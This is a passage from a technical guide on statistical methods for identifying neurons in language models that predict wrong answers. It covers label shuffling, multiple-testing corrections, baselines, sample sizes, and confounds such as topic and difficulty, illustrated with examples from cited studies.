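
### Several answers to the same question

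Shuffling treats the answers as interchangeable, which is wrong if several answer the same question. Suppose there are ten answers to each of 200 questions, and the model gets 100 of the questions wrong every time and the other 100 right every time. At the last prompt token, a neuron's activation is the same for all ten answers to a question. The table therefore has 2,000 rows but only 200 different observations. The correct standard error is 0.041, but shuffling the rows individually gives 0.013.

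If the researcher shuffles the 2,000 labels individually, the highest score a useless neuron can get by chance will appear to be about 0.56, but it could actually be as high as 0.70. About 45,000 useless neurons would score above 0.56.

The problem is smaller at the answer tokens, where activations differ between answers to the same question. As a rough guide, the variance increases by a factor of

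$$1 + (m-1)\,r_a r_l$$

where *m* is the number of answers per question, and $r_a$ and $r_l$ are the correlations between two answers to the same question in activation and in label. With ten answers and both correlations at 0.5, the factor is 3.25, so the standard error is 1.8 times as large as the formula implies.

The easiest solution is to keep one answer per question. If a researcher keeps more, the labels must be shuffled in groups. When answers to the same question always share a label, the researcher shuffles those shared labels among the questions. When they don't, the researcher moves each question's whole set of labels to another question with the same number of answers. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does the equivalent for sequences of symbols, giving each sequence all the labels from another.

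This also applies to Gao and colleagues' sparse probe, because each response supplies two rows, one for its answer tokens and one for the rest. Shuffling all the rows individually would test whether neurons distinguish answers from other words, which many surely do. Shuffling "right" and "wrong" among whole responses, then rebuilding the two classes, avoids this problem. The neuron in the earlier example, which is active on every answer token, would then score 0.83 in every shuffle, so its score of 0.83 with the true labels would be no better than chance.

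A researcher can also shuffle labels only within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict success from a model's internal state at different positions in its reasoning. Success was more common at some positions than others, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One of the paper's controls shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate the same. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Position alone therefore can't explain the result, and an unrestricted shuffle could not have shown this. Shuffling labels only among answers to the same question similarly tests whether a neuron distinguishes right from wrong answers when the question is held fixed.

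### What other baselines test

Shuffled labels are the right baseline for testing whether a neuron is related to errors at all, but they don't rule out confounds. For example, the neuron that responds to obscure people would score higher on the real labels than on any shuffled set.

Comparing the selected neurons with random ones tests whether the selected neurons are better than arbitrary ones. Gao and colleagues' H-neurons predicted errors better than random neurons did, but the random neurons also predicted errors well above chance. When a signal is this widespread, a neuron can be strongly related to errors and still score about the same as the others. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, calculates p-values from the other neurons' scores and assumes that those scores are independent. That assumption fails when neurons are correlated, as it does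 for correlated genes.

Cavus and colleagues compared the overlap between their lists of neurons with what random selection would produce. Their list of ten neurons for trivia questions and their list of eight for biomedical questions had four in common, which has a probability of about 2 in 100 quadrillion under random selection. But this calculation treats all 348,160 neurons as equally likely to be selected, while an L1 penalty favours neurons with large values, so the same neurons might appear on many lists whatever the labels are. A fairer comparison would be to fit the probe to shuffled labels on both data sets and count the shared neurons.

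One baseline is **an untrained copy** of the model, with the same architecture but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for using it. The paper trained classifiers to tell positive from negative film reviews using BERT's internal vectors, then did the same with 100 randomly initialised copies. The classifiers for every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from those for the random copies. This is probably because even random layers preserve information about which words are in a review, and a classifier can learn that "terrible" suggests a negative review.

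To use this baseline for errors, the researcher runs an untrained copy on the same questions and answers, keeps the trained model's right and wrong labels, and records the highest score. If that score is as high as the trained model's, the trained neurons may be responding only to the words in the text, which shuffling the labels wouldn't reveal. The researcher has to compare the two models' highest scores, not neurons in the same position, because the neurons of the two models don't correspond.

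The researcher can also keep the trained word vectors and randomise only the layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* did this with a small model, Pythia 160M, and tried to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation, and the output of the last random layer still explained 38%. If the fully trained model does better than this version, that supports the claim that its layers add something to what the word vectors already provide.

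**Control tasks** test whether a classifier has just memorised its examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that identify each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word an arbitrary label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help with this task, but a probe can do well by memorising each word's label. If the labels were fully shuffled instead, memorising them would not help on new text.

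A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A more flexible probe reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence of what ELMo represents. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

They also found that different baselines can lead to different conclusions. On the real task, a linear probe was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, which suggests that the layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But the probe's selectivity was 31.4 points on ELMo and only 20.6 on the untrained network. The untrained network made individual words easier to recognise, so its probe could rely more on memorisation.

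Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they reward pure memorisation and hardly resemble language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the model had random weights. The control score therefore depends on the model as well as the probe, and selectivity doesn't cleanly measure either.

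A similar control for errors would give each person or topic an arbitrary "right" or "wrong" label that applies to every question about it. A sparse probe that does well on this task may also have learned the real labels by memorising which subjects the model gets wrong. The control matters less for individual neuron scores, because a fixed formula applied to one neuron can memorise almost nothing.

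*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) makes a similar point about directions computed from differences in means. It still includes controls with random labels and with random directions, and the two controls differed more in spread than in average. Reporting only how far a score is above the control's average would have hidden this, so the paper divides that gap by the control's spread.

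| Baseline | What the researcher randomises | What beating it supports | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Which answers count as wrong | Activation is related to correctness | Any confound |
| Random neurons | Which neurons the classifier uses | The selected neurons predict better than arbitrary ones | A confound, or a signal spread over many neurons |
| Untrained copy | The model's weights | Training strengthened the association | A confound that the model learned to represent, such as difficulty |
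| Control task | The label of each word, person or topic | The classifier does more than memorise | A confound that applies to new subjects too |

### How many shuffles are enough

Suppose *k* of *B* shuffles produce a score at least as high as the true one. The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

The extra 1 counts the true labelling. If the null hypothesis holds, the true labelling is another random arrangement, and its score is equally likely to have any rank among the *B* + 1. The chance that it comes first is therefore 1/(*B* + 1), which is also the smallest p-value the test can give. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the proof and its conditions.

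Many programs compute *k*/*B* instead, which can be exactly zero. In an example from Phipson and Smyth, a geneticist tests 30,000 genes that are unrelated to the outcome, with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes will get a p-value of zero, and no correction for multiple tests can remove them because zero passes any threshold. At the same rate, 348,160 neurons would produce about 348 zeros.

To stand out among 348,160 neurons, a single neuron needs a p-value of roughly one in seven million, and under the correct rule, a p-value that low takes seven million shuffles. Recording only the highest score from each shuffle avoids this, because the whole search then counts as one test. With 999 shuffles, the p-value for that test can be as low as 0.001.

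Extra shuffles don't help if there are too few groups to rearrange. *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* (2026) tested six bilingual participants by reversing the sign of each person's effect in all 64 possible combinations, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/64, or about 0.016.

Vaddi and Vaddi's results show how much the choice of rule can matter. They shuffled the labels only 20 times for each of their 60 sparse probes, because refitting the probes took a lot of computation. With 20 shuffles, the smallest correct p-value is 1/21, or 0.0476. They report 57 p-values as .000, one as .050 and two as .600. The correct rule cannot produce any of these values, but they match 0/20, 1/20 and 12/20, so Vaddi and Vaddi must have used *k*/*B*.

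They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests and reported that 57 of the 60 results remained significant. For 57 results to pass, the 57th smallest p-value must be at most 0.05 × 57/60, or 0.0475. Under the correct rule, that p-value is 0.0476, so none of the 60 would pass.

Even that verdict depends on whether we count duplicate results separately. Six of the 60 results are duplicates, because the model gave identical answers under both prompt styles. Without them, 54 results remain, 52 of them at 0.0476. The cutoff is then 0.05 × 52/54, or 0.0481, so all 52 pass.

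Most of the probes had AUROCs far above 0.5, so they aren't necessarily flawed, but 20 shuffles are too few to separate strong results from weak ones. A science probe with an AUROC of 0.957 and a code probe with an AUROC of 0.570, whose 95% interval includes 0.5, both have a printed p-value of .000. The paper's main finding, that probes transfer poorly between subjects, doesn't have this problem because it comes from a separate test with 10,000 shuffles.

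## Deciding how many neurons to keep after hundreds of thousands of tests

Suppose a researcher tests all 348,160 neurons in the running example and keeps every one with a p-value below 0.05. About 17,400 neurons would pass even if none of them were related to errors.

The best-known warning about this is a 2009 brain-imaging study, recounted in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis made no correction for the number of places tested, so it found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content. The paper reports the same artefact in a BERT model with random weights. Some components of the model's layers correlate at p < 0.05 with whether a film review is positive, though according to the paper these correlations probably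 wouldn't survive a correction.

A correction can limit either the chance of keeping even one useless neuron or the share of useless neurons among those kept. The first limit is stricter, and the choice between them depends on how the researcher will use the list.

### Bonferroni's correction

Bonferroni's correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To limit the family-wise error rate (the chance of keeping even one useless neuron) to at most 5%, the researcher keeps only neurons with a p-value below 0.05/348,160, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. This works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, and 348,160 chances of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ add up to about 0.05. The limit holds even if the neurons are correlated.

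In a two-sided test, that p-value corresponds to a *z* of about 5.26. With 1,000 answers per group, a neuron passes if its AUROC is at least 0.568 or at most 0.432. With 100 per group, the cutoffs are 0.715 and 0.285. Among neurons that don't separate wrong answers from right ones, the most extreme AUROC is on average about 4.8 standard errors from 0.5, and it exceeds 5.26 only about one time in twenty.

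Adding neurons barely raises the threshold. For the 2.3 million neurons of Llama 3.1 70B, *z* has to be about 5.6, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.572 with 1,000 answers per group. Having too few answers can make the test impossible to pass. With 13 answers per group, there are 10,400,600 ways to choose which 13 of the 26 are wrong, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 in 10,400,600, or 1.9 × 10⁻⁷. Even a neuron that separated the groups perfectly would fail, though it would pass with 14 per group.

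*In Search of Grandmother Cells* has a similar problem. It applied Bonferroni's correction across every pairing of a neuron with a medical concept in a model for tabular data. The best pairing was significant in two of four tasks. One of the two p-values it combined for each pairing was based on the neuron's rank among all 2,304 neurons, so it can't be lower than 1/2,304. The correction multiplies that p-value by the number of pairings, which always raises it above 1. The paper acknowledges that its other measure, how exclusively a neuron responds to one concept, effectively decided every result.

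Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never keeps fewer neurons. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/348,160, the next with 0.05/348,159, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its cutoff. After 1,000 neurons pass, the cutoff has risen by only 0.3%, so the gain here is negligible. The gain matters more when there are few tests, such as the eight main ones in *Refit the Probe*.

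Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, used Holm's method on a problem very similar to ranking neurons by errors. They gave the small model GPT-2 300 sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the model failed to name the recipient in 61 of them. They then compared 24,576 sparse autoencoder features between failures and successes. About 1,200 features would have p-values below 0.05 by chance alone, and 146 passed the test after Holm's correction. They chose Holm's method over a more permissive one because they planned to read a description of every feature that passed.

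Their top feature was active almost only when the object was "the keys", a phrase on which the model failed 42 times out of 45. Its activation really does differ between failures and successes, so it passes every test in this section and no correction would remove it.

### The highest-score threshold

If many neurons are near-duplicates, the researcher is running fewer separate tests than Bonferroni's correction assumes. Westfall and Young's method accounts for this by using the highest score from each shuffle of the labels. With 999 shuffles, the researcher keeps a neuron if at most 49 of these maxima are at least as high as the neuron's score with the real labels, which gives a p-value of at most 0.05.

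For independent neurons, the threshold from shuffling is almost the same as Bonferroni's. In the earlier example of 1,000 sets of identical copies, the right p-value cutoff would be 0.05/1,000, which would lower the required AUROC from 0.568 to about 0.552. Shuffling would give this threshold even if the researcher didn't know the sets existed.

Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, measured the gain in power in simulations. They compared two groups of 50 observations on between 100 and 10,000 correlated variables, ten of which truly differed between the groups. The shuffling method had between 20% and 250% more power than Holm's, and the gains were largest when there were many variables and the correlations were high.

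They also proved that no other single threshold can do appreciably better as the number of tests grows, provided that correlations stay within small blocks and real associations are rare. The second condition is doubtful for errors, because many neurons seem to be associated with them. The threshold would still be valid, but probably stricter than necessary.

The guarantee requires subset pivotality, meaning that the p-values of the useless neurons behave the same way whether or not other neurons are related to errors. Meinshausen and colleagues note that this holds when each neuron's p-value depends only on its own column and the labels, as it does for AUROC. *GLOW*, which uses the data to build the brain regions it tests, found that the condition failed in its simulations when the real effects were strong.

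The weights of a sparse probe probably fail it too, because a neuron can get a large weight just by cancelling the topic signal in a second neuron that responds to errors. Shuffling the labels breaks the second neuron's link to errors, so the shuffled fits don't show how large the first neuron's weight can be.

### The false discovery rate

A researcher who wants a shortlist for further testing may be happy with 1,000 neurons of which 50 are useless. The false discovery rate is the expected share of useless neurons among those kept, counted as zero if the list is empty. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure holds it to 5% as follows:

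1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each neuron its own cutoff, 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests.
3. Find the last neuron on the list whose p-value is at or below its cutoff.
4. Keep that neuron and every neuron above it.

Here is the procedure for ten neurons:

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff | Benjamini–Yekutieli cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
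| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.035 | 0.0120 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |

The fifth neuron is the last one at or below its Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff, so the procedure keeps the first five. It keeps the third, even though that neuron's p-value of 0.017 is above its cutoff of 0.015, because a later neuron passed. The researcher would keep six neurons without a correction and only two with Bonferroni's, which uses a cutoff of 0.005 for every neuron.

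With 348,160 neurons, the AUROC cutoff depends on how many neurons pass. With 1,000 answers per group, the lowest-ranked neuron kept needs an AUROC of about 0.556 if the procedure keeps 100 neurons, but only about 0.541 if it keeps 10,000. The cutoff is therefore lower for a model with many error-related neurons, and more neurons unrelated to errors pass along with them.

The proof of the 5% guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of positive correlation. It generally doesn't cover two-sided tests on correlated neurons, although in practice the rate seldom exceeds its target by much. The bigger problem is that the guarantee applies to an average over many repetitions of the study. If all 1,000 sets of copies in the earlier example were useless, the procedure would keep nothing in about 95% of studies and at least 348 useless neurons in the other 5%. A researcher with one data set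 can't tell which kind of study they have.

The Benjamini–Yekutieli version is valid under any dependence between the tests. It divides every cutoff by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For ten tests the sum is 2.93, and the procedure keeps only one neuron in the table, fewer than Bonferroni's correction does. For 348,160 tests the sum is 13.3, so the cutoff is more lenient than Bonferroni's only from the 14th-ranked neuron on. If the procedure keeps 1,000 neurons, the last one needs an AUROC of about 0.557, compared with 0.549 under Benjamini–Hochberg.

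Either guarantee applies to the whole list, not to a part chosen afterwards. Suppose a researcher keeps 1,000 neurons and then writes only about the 20 in layer 16. All 20 could be useless without the rate for the whole list exceeding 5%. For claims about particular neurons, the family-wise error rate is the right one to control.

*TopoLM* (2024) used the false discovery rate to select units, defining a model's language system as every unit whose response to sentences was still significant at 0.05 after correction across all layers. Vaddi and Vaddi applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to their 60 classifiers, but this correction does not limit how many useless neurons each classifier selects.

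### How many answers are needed

A researcher can work out in advance how many answers a correction will require. With *n* answers in each group, the standard error of the AUROC is about $1/\sqrt{6n}$. To pass the cutoff 80% of the time, a neuron's true AUROC must be 0.84 standard errors beyond it. If the neuron's true AUROC is *A* and the cutoff is $z_c$ standard errors from 0.5, then

$$n \approx \frac{(z_c + 0.84)^2}{6\,(A - 0.5)^2}$$

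For Bonferroni's correction over 348,160 neurons, the numerator is about 37.2. These are the approximate numbers of answers needed in each group:

| True AUROC | One neuron chosen in advance | Benjamini–Hochberg, if it keeps 1,000 | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 33 | 90 | 155 |
| 0.60 | 130 | 360 | 620 |
| 0.55 | 520 | 1,440 | 2,500 |
| 0.52 | 3,300 | 9,000 | 15,500 |

Searching the whole model thus takes fewer than five times as many answers as testing a single neuron. Halving the distance between a neuron's AUROC and 0.5 quadruples the number of answers needed. The 1,000 answers per group in the running example are enough to detect a neuron with a true AUROC of about 0.58, but not one with 0.55. Label errors also raise the number needed, from 620 to about 970 if 10% of each group is mislabelled.

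Wrong answers are often scarcer than right ones. If the model is wrong once in twenty answers, it takes about 12,400 questions to collect 620 wrong answers. A researcher who draws a balanced set then discards most of the right answers. Keeping them all gives the same power with about 330 wrong answers and 6,200 right ones, or roughly 6,500 questions. With groups this unequal, the standard error also has to allow for a neuron's values being more spread out in one group than in the other.

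### Setting a minimum effect size

With enough answers, almost any difference will pass the Bonferroni cutoff. With 100,000 right and 100,000 wrong answers, the cutoff is an AUROC of 0.507, or a difference in means of about a fortieth of a standard deviation. If a detector using a neuron at this cutoff flagged 5% of right answers, it would flag about 5.3% of wrong ones. In a very large study, a large share of all neurons might pass, which would make the list useless as a shortlist.

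*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), which compares ways of breaking down a model's activations, reports effect sizes for this reason. In one set of comparisons, every p-value was below 0.001, but the effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) ranged from 0.38 to 3.81.

The researcher should choose a minimum score before looking at the results, based on how the neurons will be used. An AUROC of 0.60 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.36. At a 5% false-alarm rate, such a neuron would flag about 10% of wrong answers, a modest but real contribution to a detector. Neurons that are seldom active, like the earlier "rare" neuron, need a different criterion, such as a minimum share of wrong answers flagged.

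There are two ways to apply the minimum AUROC. The simpler way, which Blicharz and Grunwald used, is to require a significant p-value and an *observed* AUROC beyond the minimum, but a neuron whose true AUROC falls just short can pass by chance. The stricter way is to test whether the true AUROC exceeds the minimum. With a minimum of 0.55, 1,000 answers per group and Bonferroni's correction, a neuron would need an observed AUROC of about 0.616 (0.55 plus 5.13 standard errors, since this test is one-sided). This supports the claim that every neuron on the list has a true AUROC above 0.55, whereas significance alone supports only the claim that each one differs from 0.5.

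### Why the top scores are too high

A neuron ranks at the top partly because it is related to errors and partly by chance. Suppose 1,000 independent neurons each have a true AUROC of 0.55, and the researcher has 1,000 wrong answers and 1,000 right ones. The best neuron will score about 0.59 on these answers, but it will average 0.55 on new ones.

A strict cutoff makes the exaggeration worse for weak neurons. A neuron with a true AUROC of 0.55 passes Bonferroni's cutoff of 0.568 in only about 8% of studies, and in those studies its score averages 0.574, so its distance from 0.5 looks almost 50% larger than it is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work showing the same problem in brain imaging, where researchers who selected and measured on the same data reported spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour.

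The highest-ranked features can also be nearly tied. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's study, the top ten had *d* values between 2.66 and 2.93. When they generated new sentences with four other random seeds, a different feature came first each time, though always one from the original top five. They also seem to have chosen their best 100 features using all 300 sentences before cross-validating a classifier on the same sentences, so its AUROC of 0.927 is probably a little too high.

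The remedy is to choose neurons on one half of the questions and measure them on the other half:

1. Divide the *questions* at random, so that all answers to one question, and any near-copies of it, are in the same half.
2. Rank the neurons on the first half and fix the list, including whether each neuron is more active on wrong or right answers.
3. Score the listed neurons once on the second half and report those scores.

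The second-half scores are unbiased because luck in the first half doesn't carry over. The researcher should report them for every neuron on the list, since reporting only the high scores would be another round of selection.

When the answers are split in half, the second half needs a correction only for the neurons selected in the first. Suppose the researcher takes the 100 neurons most active on wrong answers in the first half, without testing them, and then applies Bonferroni's correction to those 100 in the second. With 500 answers per group in each half, the second cutoff is an AUROC of about 0.560, lower than the 0.568 required when all the answers go into one search. If nearly all other neurons are useless, a neuron with a true AUROC of 0.60 passes both stages about 96% of the time, compared with 99% for the single search. Splitting keeps the same limit on false neurons and also gives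 an unbiased estimate of each score, so it seems the best default for a study of ordinary size.

### Fixed cut-offs

Many neuron studies skip these corrections and keep a fixed share of neurons, such as the top 0.1%, so the length of the list doesn't show how many neurons are truly related to errors. In the running example, this rule would keep 348 neurons even if the labels were random. The lowest-ranked neuron kept would then have an AUROC of about 0.54 with 1,000 answers per group and about 0.63 with 100. If 10,000 neurons were truly related to errors, the rule would miss at least 9,652 of them.

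Studies of language and grammar often keep a fixed share of neurons. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) keeps the 1% to 5% of neurons whose activity is most concentrated on particular languages, after removing weakly active ones. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) sets its threshold at a percentile of how much a neuron's activations overlap between groups of languages. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) takes the 5% of neurons in each module with the highest *t*-statistics for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences. It describes them as activating "significantly and reliably", but being in the top 5% doesn't establish either.

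The H-neuron lists from Gao and colleagues and from Cavus and colleagues have no error guarantee for individual neurons either, because the strength of the probe's penalty largely determined how many neurons each list included.

Some studies that use a fixed cut-off test whether separate sets of data produce the same list. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) took the top 1% of units by Welch's *t* for each of 67 grammatical patterns in seven models. They made each list twice, from separate halves of the sentences, and the two lists shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the pattern, when averaged across models. When they assigned the labels at random, the procedure still returned full lists, but these overlapped by only 1.03%, about as much as two random lists would. This is good evidence that most of the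 units respond consistently, but it gives no reason to choose 1% rather than 0.5% or 5%.

In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues selected the 0.5% of neurons whose average activation rose most when a prompt contained a typo. They used 100 prompts to select the neurons, then tested the effect of switching them off on 4,900 others. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on prompts with typos fell from 86% to 73%, compared with 87% when random neurons were switched off. Accuracy on correctly spelled prompts also fell, from 100% to 84%, so the neurons weren't specific to typos. Luck in selecting the neurons can't explain these drops, because they were measured on new prompts.

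A correction for multiple tests only helps if the reported results use it. *Atomic Literary Styling* describes a Bonferroni cutoff of about 10⁻⁸ in its methods, but its headline result, that 27,122 of 32,768 neurons distinguish literary from AI-written prose, uses p < 0.05. With its sample sizes, a neuron needs a *d* of only about 0.22 to pass 0.05, but would need roughly 0.67 to pass the stated cutoff. The p-values are also probably too small, because the chunks of text overlap and so aren't independent. The paper gives the largest *d* as 1.4 in one place and 3.12 in another, so it is hard to say how many neurons would have passed the stated cutoff.

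A fixed cut-off is still useful when a study needs sets of equal size, for example to compare the effects of switching off different neurons. The researcher can estimate the error rate afterwards by shuffling the labels and counting how many neurons score at least as high as the last one kept. If the 348th neuron in the running example has an AUROC of 0.56, only about 0.6 neurons would score that high by chance on average, so well under 1% of the list is likely to be useless. At an AUROC of 0.54, the number expected by chance would be about as large as the list itself, and there would be little reason to believe any but the highest scores.

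## How difficulty, topic, length and confidence make a neuron look error-selective

Suppose a model answers 1,000 trivia questions and 1,000 medical ones. It gets 20% of the trivia questions and 70% of the medical ones wrong, for a total of 900 wrong answers and 1,100 right ones. One neuron responds to medical language, and its activation averages one standard deviation higher on medical questions than on trivia questions. Within each subject, though, its activations follow the same bell curve on wrong answers as on right ones.

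The neuron's AUROC is 0.50 within trivia and 0.50 within medicine, but 0.63 on all 2,000 answers together. This happens because 78% of the wrong answers are medical, compared with 27% of the right ones. For any neuron whose activation depends only on the subject,

$$A_{\text{pooled}} - 0.5 = (s_1 - s_0)\,(A_{\text{subject}} - 0.5)$$

where $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the shares of wrong and right answers that are medical. $A_{\text{subject}}$ is the probability that a random medical question gives a higher activation than a random trivia question, which is 0.76 for this neuron. The excess is therefore (0.778 − 0.273) × 0.26, or about 0.13.

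The standard error is 0.013, so the score is about 10 standard errors from chance, well above the 5.26 that Bonferroni's correction requires. A neuron only half a standard deviation more active on medicine would pass too. Choosing the neuron on half of the questions and measuring it on the other half doesn't correct for this, because both halves have the same mix of subjects. The score depends on how much the error rates differ between subjects. If the model got 40% of the trivia questions and 50% of the medical ones wrong, the same neuron would have an AUROC of 0.526, only two standard errors from chance.

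### Topic

Real question sets have the same problem. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured how well the question alone predicts whether Llama 3 8B will answer correctly. They gave the question to a separate text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters and trained a classifier on its output. The classifier had no access to Llama's activations or answers, yet its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six data sets.

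The highest AUROC, 0.83, came from ParaRel, a set of factual questions on which Llama's success rate varies widely by domain. It fell to 0.58 when the test questions came from domains absent from the training questions, so most of the original score must have come from recognising domains.

Seo and colleagues also trained a classifier on Llama's own internal vectors. It scored 0.89 on the original ParaRel questions, 0.06 more than the classifier that had no access to Llama. On unfamiliar domains it scored 0.70, about 0.13 more. Llama's activations therefore contain information that the question's topic does not, but the 0.70 score is a better guide to how much than the 0.89.

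Faulty labels can also create differences between topics. Seo and colleagues cite, for example, a reference list that gives "physics" as the only field of Daniel Bernoulli, who was also a mathematician. If such gaps are common in one domain, right answers there will often count as wrong, and neurons that respond to the domain will rise in the ranking.

Differences in topic may partly explain why lists of H-neurons differ between data sets. No neuron appeared on all three lists that Cavus and colleagues made for Gemma 3 4B, and Vaddi and Vaddi found that classifiers trained on one subject worked poorly on others.

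### Difficulty

Questions on the same topic also differ in difficulty, and the usual way of choosing answers exaggerates these differences. Under the ten-out-of-ten filter of Gao and colleagues, no question can contribute both a right and a wrong answer, so comparing right answers with wrong ones also compares easy questions with hard ones.

As an idealised case, suppose the chance of a wrong answer is spread evenly across questions, from 0 to 1, and a neuron's activation equals this chance. The neuron can't distinguish wrong attempts from right ones at the same question. If the researcher takes one answer per question without filtering, its AUROC is still 0.83. The ten-out-of-ten filter makes difficulty and correctness almost the same variable, which raises the AUROC above 0.99999 and the difference between the neuron's average activations on wrong and right answers from 0.33 to 0.83.

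Activations contain a lot of information about difficulty, so difficulty can confound the ranking. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) used linear classifiers to predict human difficulty ratings of competition maths problems from activations, with correlations of up to 0.88. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used activations from before the model began its answer to predict both human ratings and the model's own success rate. The correlations were 0.83 to 0.87 for human ratings, but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the success rate. A neuron might therefore respond to problems that people find hard, even when the model does well on them. Correcting for human ratings also won't fully correct for how difficult the problems are for the model.

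Yoon and colleagues found that individual feed-forward neurons carry information about difficulty, using almost the same method as a ranking by errors. In *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (2026), they selected neurons by comparing each one's average activation on easier and harder maths problems, at the last token of the question. They then used these neurons to decide how many answers the model should sample. With Gemma 3 4B, their method needed about 5 samples per problem on a standard maths test, compared with nearly 11 for the best competing method, with no loss of accuracy.

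This is good evidence that the neurons as a group carry information about difficulty, but weak evidence about any one of them, because the rule as printed keeps every neuron with a higher average on the easier problems, however small the gap. About half of the neurons that carry no information about difficulty would pass by chance.

### Predicting errors before there is an answer

Activations at the last token of the question can predict a mistake in the answer, though they come too early to reflect the mistake itself. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested how well these activations predict mistakes in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's residual stream at this token, then had the model answer at temperature 0, so it always picked its most likely token.

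Each model's "correctness direction" is the difference between the average vector for questions it got right and the average vector for questions it got wrong. A question's score is how far its vector lies along that direction. The best layer was chosen on 10,000 trivia questions, which were not used again.

For comparison, they trained another classifier on embeddings of the question text, produced by a separate OpenAI model. This classifier learned which questions each model had got wrong, but had no access to the model's activations. They trained both methods only on TriviaQA. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

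| Test questions | Model's activations | Question text only |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On new trivia questions, the text classifier did better than the activations in five of the six models. An AUROC of around 0.8 on trivia therefore doesn't show that a signal depends on the model that gave the answers, let alone on the error. The nine neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected in Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia. The comparison is rough because the models and questions were different, but a classifier can evidently reach the same range without access to the answer.

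In the other rows, the activations usually did much better than the text classifier on birth years, cities and simple arithmetic. They seem to contain information about what the model can answer that isn't in the wording of the question, though it is still information about the question. On word problems, neither method was much better than chance.

The same confound can affect activations measured during the answer. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) splits the AUROC into comparisons between answers to the same problem and comparisons between answers to different problems. A score that depends only on the problem has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the same-problem pairs, because the two answers always tie. With only one answer per problem, there are no such pairs, and difficulty alone could produce any AUROC.

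Bulut then reconstructed a published result in which a classifier predicted success from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning. After four tokens, the AUROC was 0.849 when pooled across problems but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. In a set of 192,000 solutions, an estimate of problem difficulty reached 0.873 without using any of the reasoning being scored.

Difficulty level doesn't fully explain how a classifier separates wrong answers from right ones. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) tested a correctness classifier on maths problems at five difficulty levels in three models. Error rates ranged from 3.7% to 74.8%, yet the classifier's AUROC was nearly the same at every level. It also did better than a model asked to judge whether the answer was correct, for all 15 combinations of model and level. A classifier that had learned only the difficulty level would do no better than chance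 within each level. The classifier could still be relying on difficulty, because problems at the same level vary in difficulty and the levels are human ratings, which don't match what a model finds hard.

### Length and wandering

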